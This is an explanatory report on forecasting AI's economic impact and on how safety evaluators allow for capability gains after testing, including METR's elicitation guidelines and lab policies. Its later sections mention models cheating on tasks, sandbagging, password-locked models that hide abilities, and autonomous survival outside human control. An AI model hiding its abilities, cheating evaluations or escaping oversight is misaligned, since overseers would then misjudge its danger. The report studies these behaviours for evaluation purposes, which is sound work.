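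To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined exposure ratings with records of how people use Claude. They took the order of the steps from a catalogue of business processes and, for O*NET occupations, had a language model infer it. In both datasets, the steps that AI performed were next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. Where the exposed steps were more scattered, AI performed a smaller share of the work, even at the same share of exposed steps. These are correlations from an early stage of adoption, but they support the conclusion that counting exposed tasks is not enough.

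Over a longer period, companies can also change which tasks belong to which job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors. If AI reads the images, a hospital could add supervising the AI to the radiologist's job, or give that work to a specialist. Gans points out that a study that assumes fixed job boundaries may understate the effect on workers if companies split jobs between specialists, and overstate it if they combine tasks into broader roles.

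Freelance work already shows some regrouping of tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), the study by OpenAI and Upwork, compared AI-related job posts with other posts that had a similar number of tasks. The AI-related posts more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related work, after accounting for the type of work and the month. Chin and colleagues sorted the posts into the same 400 or so tasks in every period, so they could detect new combinations more easily than new tasks.

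### Early evidence from easy tasks

Forecasts like Acemoglu's may be too low because of omitted tasks and reorganised work. Acemoglu replies that even 0.66% may be too high, because the early experiments involved easy tasks. Benchmarks have a similar bias. MIT Sloan's example of a hard task is diagnosing a persistent cough. A doctor has to consider the patient's history and circumstances, and may not find out for weeks whether the diagnosis was right.

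Benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear outcomes because a program can grade them, and economists prefer such tasks because they can measure the time saved. Both therefore collect most of their evidence on the kinds of tasks AI tends to do best. An economist who applies the results to harder work may overestimate the time saved, just as a reader of benchmark scores may overestimate how well a model does ordinary office work.

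The earlier objections still apply despite this reply. The saving on a typical existing task may be smaller than 27% of labour costs, while new tasks and reorganised work add gains that the formula leaves out. Whether 0.66% is too high or too low depends on which error is larger, and neither the experiments nor the task ratings can show which is.

### A tenfold speed-up that saves 18% of the time

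A benchmark tests whether a system can do a task, but a forecaster also needs to know what the system costs, who will use it and how much of the job remains.

Suppose a task takes up a fifth of a 40-hour week, and a new agent makes it ten times as fast. The task shrinks from 8 hours to 48 minutes, but the other 32 hours stay the same. The week's work now takes 32.8 hours, a saving of 18%. If there is enough demand, the worker can use the time to produce 22% more. In general, output per hour rises by a factor of

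1 / (1 − f + f/k)

where f is the share of time that the task used to take and k is how many times faster it becomes.

| Change | Hours for the same work | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The task becomes 5 times as fast | 33.6 | +19% |
| The task becomes 10 times as fast | 32.8 | +22% |
| The task takes no time at all | 32.0 | +25% |
| The task becomes 10 times as fast and the other work takes a quarter less time | 24.8 | +61% |

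Doubling the speed-up from 5 to 10 with a better scaffold would be an impressive result on a benchmark of this one task, but it would raise the worker's output by only about 3 more percentage points. Most of the remaining gain has to come from the other 32 hours, so reorganisation matters, as the last row shows.

Checking the agent's work for two hours a week would lower the saving from 18% to 13%. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked, and human attention has become the main limit on what the agents can produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

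The remaining work can also become more valuable. Gans describes a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can think more about strategy. Better service at a lower price may then attract more clients. A calculation of hours saved would leave out this benefit, but also the possibility that clients don't want more legal work and the firm employs fewer lawyers.

The two kinds of shortfall also differ in how quickly people can remove them. Switching on two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. A company that wants the gain in the last row of the table has to redesign jobs, retrain people and perhaps replace its software. In 66 interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. They described few layoffs but less hiring. The companies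 all use Anthropic's Claude, so they have probably gone further with AI than most.

### How have past forecasts fared?

Epoch AI reviewed the methods researchers had used by 2023 to predict automation. Some researchers rate the features of each task, as Eloundou and colleagues did. Others compare task descriptions with the wording of AI patents, or ask AI experts when machines will be able to do a job.

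Estimates of automation risk depend heavily on the method. In 2013, Frey and Osborne put about half of US employment at high risk, based partly on whether AI researchers thought machines could do whole occupations. In 2016, Arntz and colleagues looked at the individual tasks within jobs and found only 9% of jobs at high risk across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Progress in AI can't explain the difference, since it would have raised the estimate.

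Epoch AI then compared several measures, occupation by occupation. Among those designed for AI, the two most closely correlated shared only 8% of their variance (a correlation of about 0.28), and the others did not correlate at all. Low agreement doesn't show which measure is wrong, and the measures may capture different aspects of AI. But predictions of which jobs will change could differ greatly depending on which measure is used.

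One of the two forecasts that agreed best, by Felten and colleagues, links progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities each occupation requires. Felten and colleagues decided themselves which benchmark was relevant to which ability, with advice from computer science PhD students. Such a forecast can therefore repeat a benchmark's errors, and add new ones if the links are wrong.

These measures have been difficult to check against events. Most rate how automatable a job is compared with others but give no date, so nobody can say when they have failed. Epoch AI cites one study of job advertisements, which found that companies more exposed to AI had cut hiring for exposed roles. The result held for three different measures, though less firmly for one, so it does little to show which is best.

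Earlier forecasts of other economic changes have a poor record too. In a study of AI's effects on the labour market, Anthropic cites a well-known estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. The US government's forecasts of which occupations will grow have usually been right about the direction, but they have been hardly more accurate than extending past trends in a straight line.

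### The economy in late 2026

The clearest economic effect of AI so far comes from spending on it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to simulate the US economy without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But companies imported most of the equipment, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the rise in the stock market.

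These figures measure the extra demand from building data centres and from richer shareholders. Acemoglu's 0.66% is similar in size but measures productivity gains from using AI. Furman left such gains out of the simulation and calls the signs of them so far "debatable and not large".

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. AI is probably not the main reason. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity growth has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure rose only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of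 2026, while output per hour rose about 2.5%.

Acemoglu's estimate comes to less than 0.07% a year, which is far too small to detect amid the normal variation in these statistics, so the data can't confirm or refute it. They are evidence against AI having produced a large jump in productivity across the economy by early 2026.

Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues. Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 show that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing.

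The effects on employment are also small so far. Anthropic compared workers in the occupations where people use AI most with workers in occupations where people hardly use it. Unemployment had not clearly risen more in the first group since ChatGPT's release, though the method could miss a difference of less than about 1 percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in the occupations most exposed to AI, but this result was barely statistically significant.

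### Theoretical exposure and actual use

Anthropic's study also compares what AI could theoretically speed up with what people use Claude for. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical figure is 94% and the figure for observed use is 33%. The theoretical figure comes from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, with half credit for tasks that need added software.

The 61-point difference is not a measure of unused ability, because the observed figure counts only Claude, only work-related use and only tasks that people bring to it often enough. It also gives half weight to tasks where Claude assists a person instead of working alone. If people used Claude for every task in an occupation but always as an assistant, the occupation would score 50%. The 94% figure also allows for software that the raters of 2023 only imagined.

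The ratings were broadly right about the kinds of tasks people would use AI for. Of the Claude use that Anthropic matched to O*NET tasks, 97% involved tasks the raters had marked as exposed with or without added software. But this comparison can't reveal new kinds of work, because it sorts all use into tasks already on the O*NET list.

People also differ in how much time they save with AI. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 26% of US adults who use AI at work said that a task well suited to AI took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's staff do different work and may be more enthusiastic about AI, but they have also arranged much of their work around agents. Some of the difference probably comes from tools and habits that other companies could adopt.

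Slow economic effects are therefore weak evidence that models lack ability. A model may be able to do a task that few companies have given it, or speed up a task that takes little of anyone's time. Statistics can also miss the gain. In the US, software that a company writes for its own use is counted in GDP largely at what it cost to make. If an agent does a year's programming in 11 days, as in the rewrite of Bun, the value that GDP records for that work may fall.

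High benchmark scores are also weak evidence that large effects will follow. The model may succeed only on tasks with clear instructions. In METR's study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the programming solutions that passed the tests. Some obstacles would remain even if the model did the task perfectly. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed to a language model alone. Anthropic agrees that a model could speed up this task, but had not observed anyone using Claude for it. If the law requires a person to authorise the refill, a better model or scaffold won't remove that requirement.

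## How do evaluators allow for improvements made after a test?

A developer may release a model because it scored low on a test for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack. An error in that score matters much more than one on a coding leaderboard, where a user can switch to another assistant. People will keep building scaffolds for the model after its release, and one may bring out an ability that the tester missed. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a larger token budget alone raised the length of task that the best models could do from about 2 hours to about 14. If the danger level had been set at 8 hours, those models would have been below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

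After a test, users may find better prompts and tools, and someone who steals the model can fine-tune it. METR's 2024 guidelines, written for this situation, let a tester estimate what a moderate amount of further work would bring out, without doing all of that work first. Actively trying to draw out a model's abilities also makes it harder for a developer to adjust the model so that it fails a test's particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability.

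### METR's guidelines step by step

1. Start with the best available version. The model needs at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, and a scaffold with a command line and a way to manage long tasks. If the developer has several versions of the model or scaffold, the highest-scoring one counts.
2. Improve the agent on a separate set of development tasks. The tester finds the main causes of failure and fixes them through training or changes to the scaffold. The tester can stop after dealing with every major cause, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing.
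3. Run the real test, read every failed run and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them.
4. Handle each kind of failure differently, as described below.
5. Look for warning signs. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test suggests overfitting.
6. Write a report. The testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover later gains.

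METR sorts failures into three kinds:

- A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. The tester fixes the problem and reruns the task, or just counts the run as a success.
- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept or lose track of information from early in a long task. The tester tries to reduce such failures on the development tasks but leaves them uncorrected in the test.
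- A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand that could cause trouble elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less would hurt it on other tasks. The tester can treat a trade-off as spurious, or work on it with the development tasks and accept whatever failures remain.

### One failure log, three conclusions

Suppose a developer tests a model on 40 hacking tasks. It considers a model dangerous if it can solve 60% of them, and it adds a safety margin of 10 points, so it will release the model only if the score is below 50%. The model solves 14 tasks, or 35%, which looks safe. The log of the 26 failures shows the following:

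| What went wrong | Failures | Kind | Solved after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold cut off the instructions | 3 | Spurious | 2 |
| The model refused | 4 | Spurious | 3 |
| It submitted without checking | 3 | Spurious | 3 |
| It checked too much and ran out of tokens | 4 | Trade-off | not rerun |
| It misunderstood a technical concept | 7 | Real | not rerun |
| It forgot information from earlier in the task | 5 | Real | not rerun |

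Fixing the spurious failures adds 8 solved tasks, bringing the total to 22, or 55%. That score is below the danger level but inside the margin, so the developer should not release the model without further safeguards.

The result depends on how the tester classifies the failures. If the tester counted the three unchecked submissions as real failures, the score would be 19 out of 40, or 47.5%, and the developer could release the model. If the tester instead treated the trade-offs as spurious and the model then solved all four of those tasks, the score would be 65%, above the danger level itself.

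METR wants an outside reviewer to be able to confirm from the transcripts that the tester classified each remaining failure correctly. It is stricter about corrections that lower a score. A tester may discard a success as memorised only with specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a known solution. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, trained to hide its abilities unless it sees a password. A good procedure should reveal the hidden abilities without the password.

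When METR published the guidelines, it hadn't yet run a full evaluation with them or tested whether failures fall into these groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The guidelines also don't explain how to calculate a safety margin.

### A margin in practice

METR had to allow for later improvements when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within about six months, either by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by surviving on their own outside human control.

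The model's time horizon at a 50% success rate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then looked for reasons why this might be too low:

- It tried the Codex scaffold and a simple one that condensed long histories. Both seemed to do worse than METR's own scaffold, although the task sets differed slightly.
- It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far. Tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly.
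- It removed seven faulty tasks, which raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- It counted runs in which the model had cheated as successes, which raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes.

METR extended the past trend in OpenAI's models and took the upper end of the forecast range. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value. METR thought most other ways of extending the trend would give a time horizon below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too short for either danger.

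A margin of this kind has to cover two sources of improvement:

upper estimate = h × e × g

where h is the measured time horizon, e is the factor by which better elicitation could raise it for the same model, and g is the growth from newer models. METR's forecast allows for uncertainty in h and g but has no separate allowance for e. If better elicitation could lengthen the horizon by half, the forecast would rise to about 20 hours. The corrections for faulty tasks and cheating correspond to factors of about 1.3 and 1.4, so this isn't a remote possibility. On the other hand, METR had found that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on its tasks, which gave it some extra room.

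METR also relied on OpenAI's statement that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

### Can anyone estimate the untapped gain?

*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that evaluators consistently set e too low. To estimate it correctly, they would have to be better at elicitation than the researchers of the next two, five or ten years. If they aren't, a model may pass a danger level long before any test detects it.

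Some of the commenters who disagree expect more from the next model than from better scaffolds. One doubts that the best scaffold available in three years would help more than waiting six months for a better model, and points out that METR's scaffold work on GPT-4 added far less than OpenAI's post-training did. Later results on SWE-bench Verified also fit this view, because a newer model in a 100-line scaffold outscored the best elaborate scaffold of 2024.

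GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 once ARC Prize let it use OpenAI's memory features. Those features already existed, and a tester who followed METR's rule about using the best available scaffold would have switched them on. The case is therefore a weak counterexample, because it shows the effect of poor elicitation rather than of techniques invented after the test.

The margin for the current model still matters even if the next model brings larger gains. The next model will have its own tests before release, but a new scaffold for the current model may appear after its tests are over. If the current model is already close to a danger level, even a smaller gain can push it past.

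Another commenter suggests a way to set an upper limit on the gap. Training has probably brought out most of what models can do on tasks that a program can check, so an evaluator could assume that better elicitation would raise a model's performance on messy tasks to the level it already reaches on checkable ones. If the model completes 80% of checkable tasks and 40% of messy tasks of similar difficulty, the evaluator would plan for 80% on both. This gives a usable number, but someone has to decide which tasks are similarly difficult.

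The same commenter finds it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation could make models much more helpful to people building biological weapons. This is a large exception for safety testers, because a small average gap on programming tasks, where companies have worked hardest to raise scores, is weak evidence about abilities they have tried to suppress.

A model might also hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes fine-tuning the model directly on the dangerous kind of task, so that training penalises deliberate failure. This works less well if the model hides the ability only on the test tasks, or if human graders can't tell a poor attempt from a good one. Evaluators can't use past scaffold improvements to estimate how large a margin they would need to allow for sandbagging.

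Attempts to calculate from past gains how large an allowance evaluators should make have not settled the question. Lifland and colleagues calculated a trend for SaferAI, but it depended on a guessed constant. An allowance for one model over a few months, based on repeated tests, is more defensible than a general rate for all techniques, but it is still a judgement about how much the testers have missed.

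### What companies and the EU require

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, required the company to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, keep a sixfold buffer below dangerous levels and retest every three months to account for improvements made after training. Anthropic dropped these figures in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in the changelog that specific methods go out of date, and that the science of evaluation is not mature enough to predict the right buffer. Testing every three months had also forced teams to run frequent evaluations instead of more thorough ones.

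Under the replacement rules, testers still had to match the effort they expected from potential attackers and estimate informally how further research would raise scores. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next danger level. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and has neither an elicitation rule nor a numerical margin. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to give its evidence and justify its conclusions. The August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

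OpenAI also tests for abilities that could cause severe harm. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, the company treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities. It plans to run automated tests often and rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company wants frequent tests because it can now improve models without a major new training run, so a schedule based only on those runs would miss some of the gains.

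The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on Astra, then an upcoming model. From internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI had concluded that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber abilities in the model. Responding at that point, before a test proves the ability, partly serves as a safety margin. But how early OpenAI responds depends on what its experts regard as ruled out.

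METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical company might implement the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The draft also draws on a Californian law and existing company policies, and METR warns that it may not fully comply with the code.

| | Elicitation | Allowance for untapped ability | Retesting |
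|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No specific rule | Written analysis of the remaining risk, with no fixed margin | Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | Result of one-time elicitation is a lower bound | Responded in August 2026 because it could not rule out a critical ability | Cheap tests often, rigorous ones less often |
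| METR's draft for the EU code | State-of-the-art techniques | Safety margins that depend on the uncertainty | Full assessment before release, after material changes and, with some exceptions, every six months for the most capable models |

METR's draft also includes lighter tests during development whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubles, after each round of post-training, and before the company gives the model new tools. The draft is the only one of the three that makes new tools a reason to test again. Anthropic's policy requires it to report evaluation results for every model that a Risk Report covers, but not to rerun old tests in newer scaffolds.

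Other companies' policies don't all cover elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts seven that do, including Google DeepMind's, and twelve that cover safeguards for released models. A company can therefore promise to act on a dangerous test result without committing to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

### Ways to keep scores useful

Testers can also change how they run and report tests, which makes the result depend less on a guessed margin.

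Using one standard scaffold is the cheapest option. It also keeps scores comparable across models and years, as mini-SWE-agent does on SWE-bench. But the scaffold may suit some models badly. GPT-5 did much worse in Terminus-2 than in Codex, so a developer that had tested it for a dangerous ability only in Terminus-2 could have made the wrong decision. A standard scaffold also becomes less representative as people build better ones.

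Running several scaffolds and reporting the best score catches such mismatches, but testing five scaffolds costs about five times as much as testing one. The best score is also partly luck, and it is a poor measure of progress because adding a scaffold can raise it even when no model has improved.

For ranking models, an average over several scaffolds is more useful than the maximum. In the statistical model of *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, the highest reliability that a ranking can reach, however many tasks it uses, is

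V / (V + W/k)

where V is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, W is the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and k is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, one scaffold gives at most 0.5, two give 0.67 and four give 0.8. Using more benchmarks helps too. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

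Reporting performance across a range of budgets shows whether a score was still rising when the test ended. The main expense is running the test at the largest budget, since the same runs also supply the scores at smaller budgets. Readers get a curve instead of a single number, which is less convenient, and two models' curves may cross, in which case their ranking depends on the budget. Each curve also describes only one scaffold.

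Hidden tasks make it harder for models to memorise answers and for engineers to tune a scaffold to the test. Renewing the tasks can also narrow the coverage gap if the designers add kinds of work that were missing. But good tasks are expensive to write, and secrecy makes errors harder to find. Outside engineers could repair SWE-Bench Pro, for example, because they could read its public tasks. Scores on new tasks also can't be compared with earlier scores unless the tester runs some older models on the new tasks.

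None of these methods can measure what a model will do in a scaffold that doesn't exist yet, so testers have to retest the model later. This is expensive, which is why ARC Prize didn't retest earlier models when it improved its prompt. If testers replace the old scores, they lose the record of progress. Running both the old standard scaffold and the best current one would preserve that record, at about twice the cost. For a safety decision, a developer could limit the cost by retesting only the models that came close to a danger level.

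Retesting protects people only if the developer can still act on the result. While a model stays on the developer's secure servers, the developer can rerun its tests as scaffolds improve and add safeguards or withdraw access if the model becomes dangerous. Once anyone can download the model, later tests can only be used to warn people. The margin at release then has to cover every scaffold and round of fine-tuning that anyone might apply to the model for as long as copies exist. Redwood Research points out that a team of testers can stand in for a small group of attackers, but not for the entire machine-learning research community.
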